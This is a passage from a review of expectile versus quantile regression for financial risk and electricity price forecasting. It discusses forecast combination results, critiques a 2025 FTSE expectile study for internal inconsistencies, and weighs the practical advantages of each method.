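A forecaster can also combine expectile-based and quantile-based forecasts. *A DARE for VaR* (Hamidi, Hurlin and colleagues, 2015) takes a weighted average of several autoregressive expectile models, with weights that can change over time, and tests it against traditional methods on the French stock market. That average includes only expectile models, and adding quantile models should help more, because errors are less alike across the two families than within one.

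In *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, James Taylor and Chao Wang combined forecasts from 90 methods. Of these, 18 were autoregressive quantile models, 9 were autoregressive expectile models, and most of the rest were GARCH models. They forecast the 2.5% quantile and the expected shortfall of six stock indices. Taylor and Wang refitted each method every day on the previous 1,800 days and evaluated the combinations on the last 1,800 days, which ended in May 2022.

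Skill is the percentage improvement in score over historical simulation from the last 250 days. Picking the method with the best recent record each day gave a skill of 15.4% on the pinball loss. The simple average of all 90 methods gave 16.0%, and a weighted average with weights chosen to minimise past scores gave 16.4%. Every combination tested beat picking a single method.

A pool of only six methods, chosen to be both accurate and different from one another, did even better. It contained two simple benchmarks, two GARCH models, one quantile model based on daily returns and one expectile model based on realised volatility. Taylor and Wang score only the combinations, so their results don't show which family forecasts better. The results do suggest that a forecaster with working models of both kinds should average their forecasts before spending much time choosing between them.

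### The 2025 FTSE study

The strongest claims for expectiles come from Oketunji (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Management in Volatile Markets with an Expectile-Based Framework*. The study covers 5,217 daily returns of the FTSE 100 index, with models estimated on 2004 to 2019 and tested on 2020 to 2023. At the 5% level, it reports the following:

| Method | Share of returns below forecast | Pinball loss |
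|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 12.1% | 0.0847 |
| GARCH, normal errors | 8.5% | 0.0623 |
| GARCH, Student t errors | 6.4% | 0.0445 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 5.5% | 0.0398 |
| Expectile model | 5.0% | 0.0312 |

The expectile model's reported loss is 22% lower than its best rival's, but the study's design would not show that expectiles are responsible even if every number were right. None of the rivals is a quantile regression. The only expectile equation whose estimates Oketunji reports uses the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, and the rivals do not. Oketunji also describes several other expectile models, with changing levels, regimes or thresholds, but does not identify which model made the forecasts.

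The reported numbers raise more serious doubts. The formula sums the loss over the test period. With the reported standard deviation of 1.21% a day, even a perfect forecast for normal returns would have a total loss of about 1.3 over the roughly 1,050 test days, but the reported totals are between 0.03 and 0.08. If these are daily averages instead, they are more than 20 times too large. The p-values do not match the exceedance counts either. For filtered historical simulation, 58 exceedances give a p-value of about 0.43 in the standard test, not the reported 0.651.

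Oketunji writes that higher volatility goes with more extreme losses, but the published coefficients have the opposite signs, so the lower expectiles move up towards zero when volatility or the VIX rises. If the VIX is in its usual units, a VIX of 30 and a matching daily volatility of 1.9% put the 0.05-expectile at about +0.5% and the 0.95-expectile at −0.2%, so the two cross.

Part of the crash may be missing from the data as well. The text describes daily moves of more than 10% in March 2020, but the worst return in the table of summary statistics is −9.26%. The worst day in Taylor and Wang's data for the same index is −10.1%. The theory section also reverses the balance condition and states that quantiles and expectiles coincide for symmetric distributions, which is false even for the normal. With so many inconsistencies, the study provides no usable evidence for either method.

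### Boosting and neural networks

Recent machine-learning work has developed both methods but has rarely included them in the same test. März and *CatBoostLSS* fit boosted expectiles to Munich rents to demonstrate their programs, not to compare forecasts.

*From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models* (Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino, 2025) presents a network whose quantile forecasts are easier to interpret because each one is built from separate curves for the input variables. The network predicted day-ahead electricity prices about as accurately as ordinary quantile networks and networks that predict the parameters of a chosen distribution. Given these similar results, an expectile network would probably perform similarly, but someone would have to test one on the same prices to find out.

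Neural networks have also weakened the argument that expectiles are needed for expected shortfall. Yu (2025), in *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness*, estimates it in two steps, with one network for the quantile and a second for the shortfall. The reason this can work is easy to derive. For a lower tail, define

Z = q − (q−Y)₊ / α

If q is the true α-quantile, the mean of Z is the expected shortfall, so regressing Z on the predictors estimates the expected shortfall. The derivative of the mean of Z with respect to q is 1 − F(q)/α, which is zero at the true quantile, so small errors in the first network's quantile estimate have almost no effect on the second network. Yu trains the second network with the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, so that extreme outcomes do not dominate the fit.

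### When each method has the advantage

Estimation error has little effect on forecasts when the sample is long. With normal errors, a linear quantile model with 4 coefficients and 1,800 days has a pinball score about 0.8% worse at the 2.5% level because of estimation error. A better estimator of the same model could recover at most that much, which is less than the 1.2% gained by weighting the pool of 90 forecasts instead of picking one. With 365 days and 5 weights, the loss at that level is nearly 5%, so a more precise method can help more. Expectiles are therefore most useful with a few hundred observations and light tails, provided the target is not too far into the tail.

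Janczura's experiment gives the clearest evidence on how tail weight affects the comparison, because it used the same data and models with and without an asinh transformation of the prices. Expectiles did slightly worse than quantiles without the transformation and slightly better with it. This agrees with the simulations, where expectile regression lost its precision under heavy tails. Financial returns do not benefit from the transformation in the same way, since most of their extremes come from changing volatility. The corresponding step for returns is to divide them by a volatility forecast.

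The amount of conversion needed depends on the quantity being forecast. Someone who wants only the 5% quantile can fit a single quantile regression, or fit 59 expectile regressions and recover a distribution from them. Matching an expectile to the quantile by counting is simpler but still takes time. *Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk* (2021) tries 100 expectile levels between zero and 2.5% and keeps the one with the right share of returns below it. Expectiles are more convenient when the target is the mean exceedance, which an expectile gives directly and a quantile does not, or when a regulation or contract defines the target as an expectile. Fernandes and colleagues argue for expectiles in risk management because they are coherent and straightforward to backtest, but neither property measures forecast accuracy.

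The choice of score can also favour one method. *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022) identifies the disproportionate weight that the asymmetric squared loss gives to distant values as a main difference from the pinball loss. In a test on river flows, for example, one flood could decide the ranking under the squared loss. Janczura and the finance studies above used the pinball loss or joint scores for quantiles and expected shortfall, which the expectile loss was not designed to optimise. The expectile models' good results are therefore more convincing, but no one has shown whether quantile models would do as well when scored on expectiles.

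### The case for quantiles

The best argument for quantiles is that people can use and check them directly. A power trader who receives a 0.95-quantile knows that the price should exceed it on about one day in twenty. Over Janczura's 731 test days, that is about 37 exceedances for each hour of the day, with a standard deviation of about 6 if the days are independent, and they are easy to count. Checking a 0.95-expectile means adding up the distances between prices and forecasts, and a few price spikes can dominate the sum. If the check fails, the trader can't easily tell whether the forecast was poor or the period was unusual.

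The 5% quantile of a transformed price can also be converted back to the original scale without simulation, artificial endpoints or a smoothing penalty. In Janczura's study, these extra steps seem to have changed the share of prices below the 5% forecast by more than the regression method did. Each step can also introduce a mistake into a forecasting system without anyone noticing.

The third advantage of quantile regression is its robustness to bad data. Many forecasting systems refit every night on data that nobody has inspected, so robustness matters more for them than for research on a carefully cleaned data set. Atanane and colleagues agree that quantile regression is more robust and easier to interpret, but caution that it may describe the tails less smoothly.

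Quantile regression also has better tools. For French electricity prices, the options available to *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) were linear quantile regression, a lasso version, additive models with smooth curves, and boosted trees. The additive models replace the pinball loss with a smooth approximation, because the kink in the original loss makes it statistically inefficient for them. This removes part of the advantage that expectiles have from their smooth loss.

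*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) finds that expectile methods are developing along the same lines as quantile methods but more slowly, perhaps because expectiles are harder to interpret. Schärer and Trutschnig note that few established nonparametric methods exist for expectiles. Gao and colleagues found that the fitting time of the standard R package, expectreg, rose sharply with the number of observations and predictors, while their own program's time hardly changed. The slowness comes from the software, since the method needs only a few weighted least-squares fits, but a forecaster today must still accept it or write a replacement.
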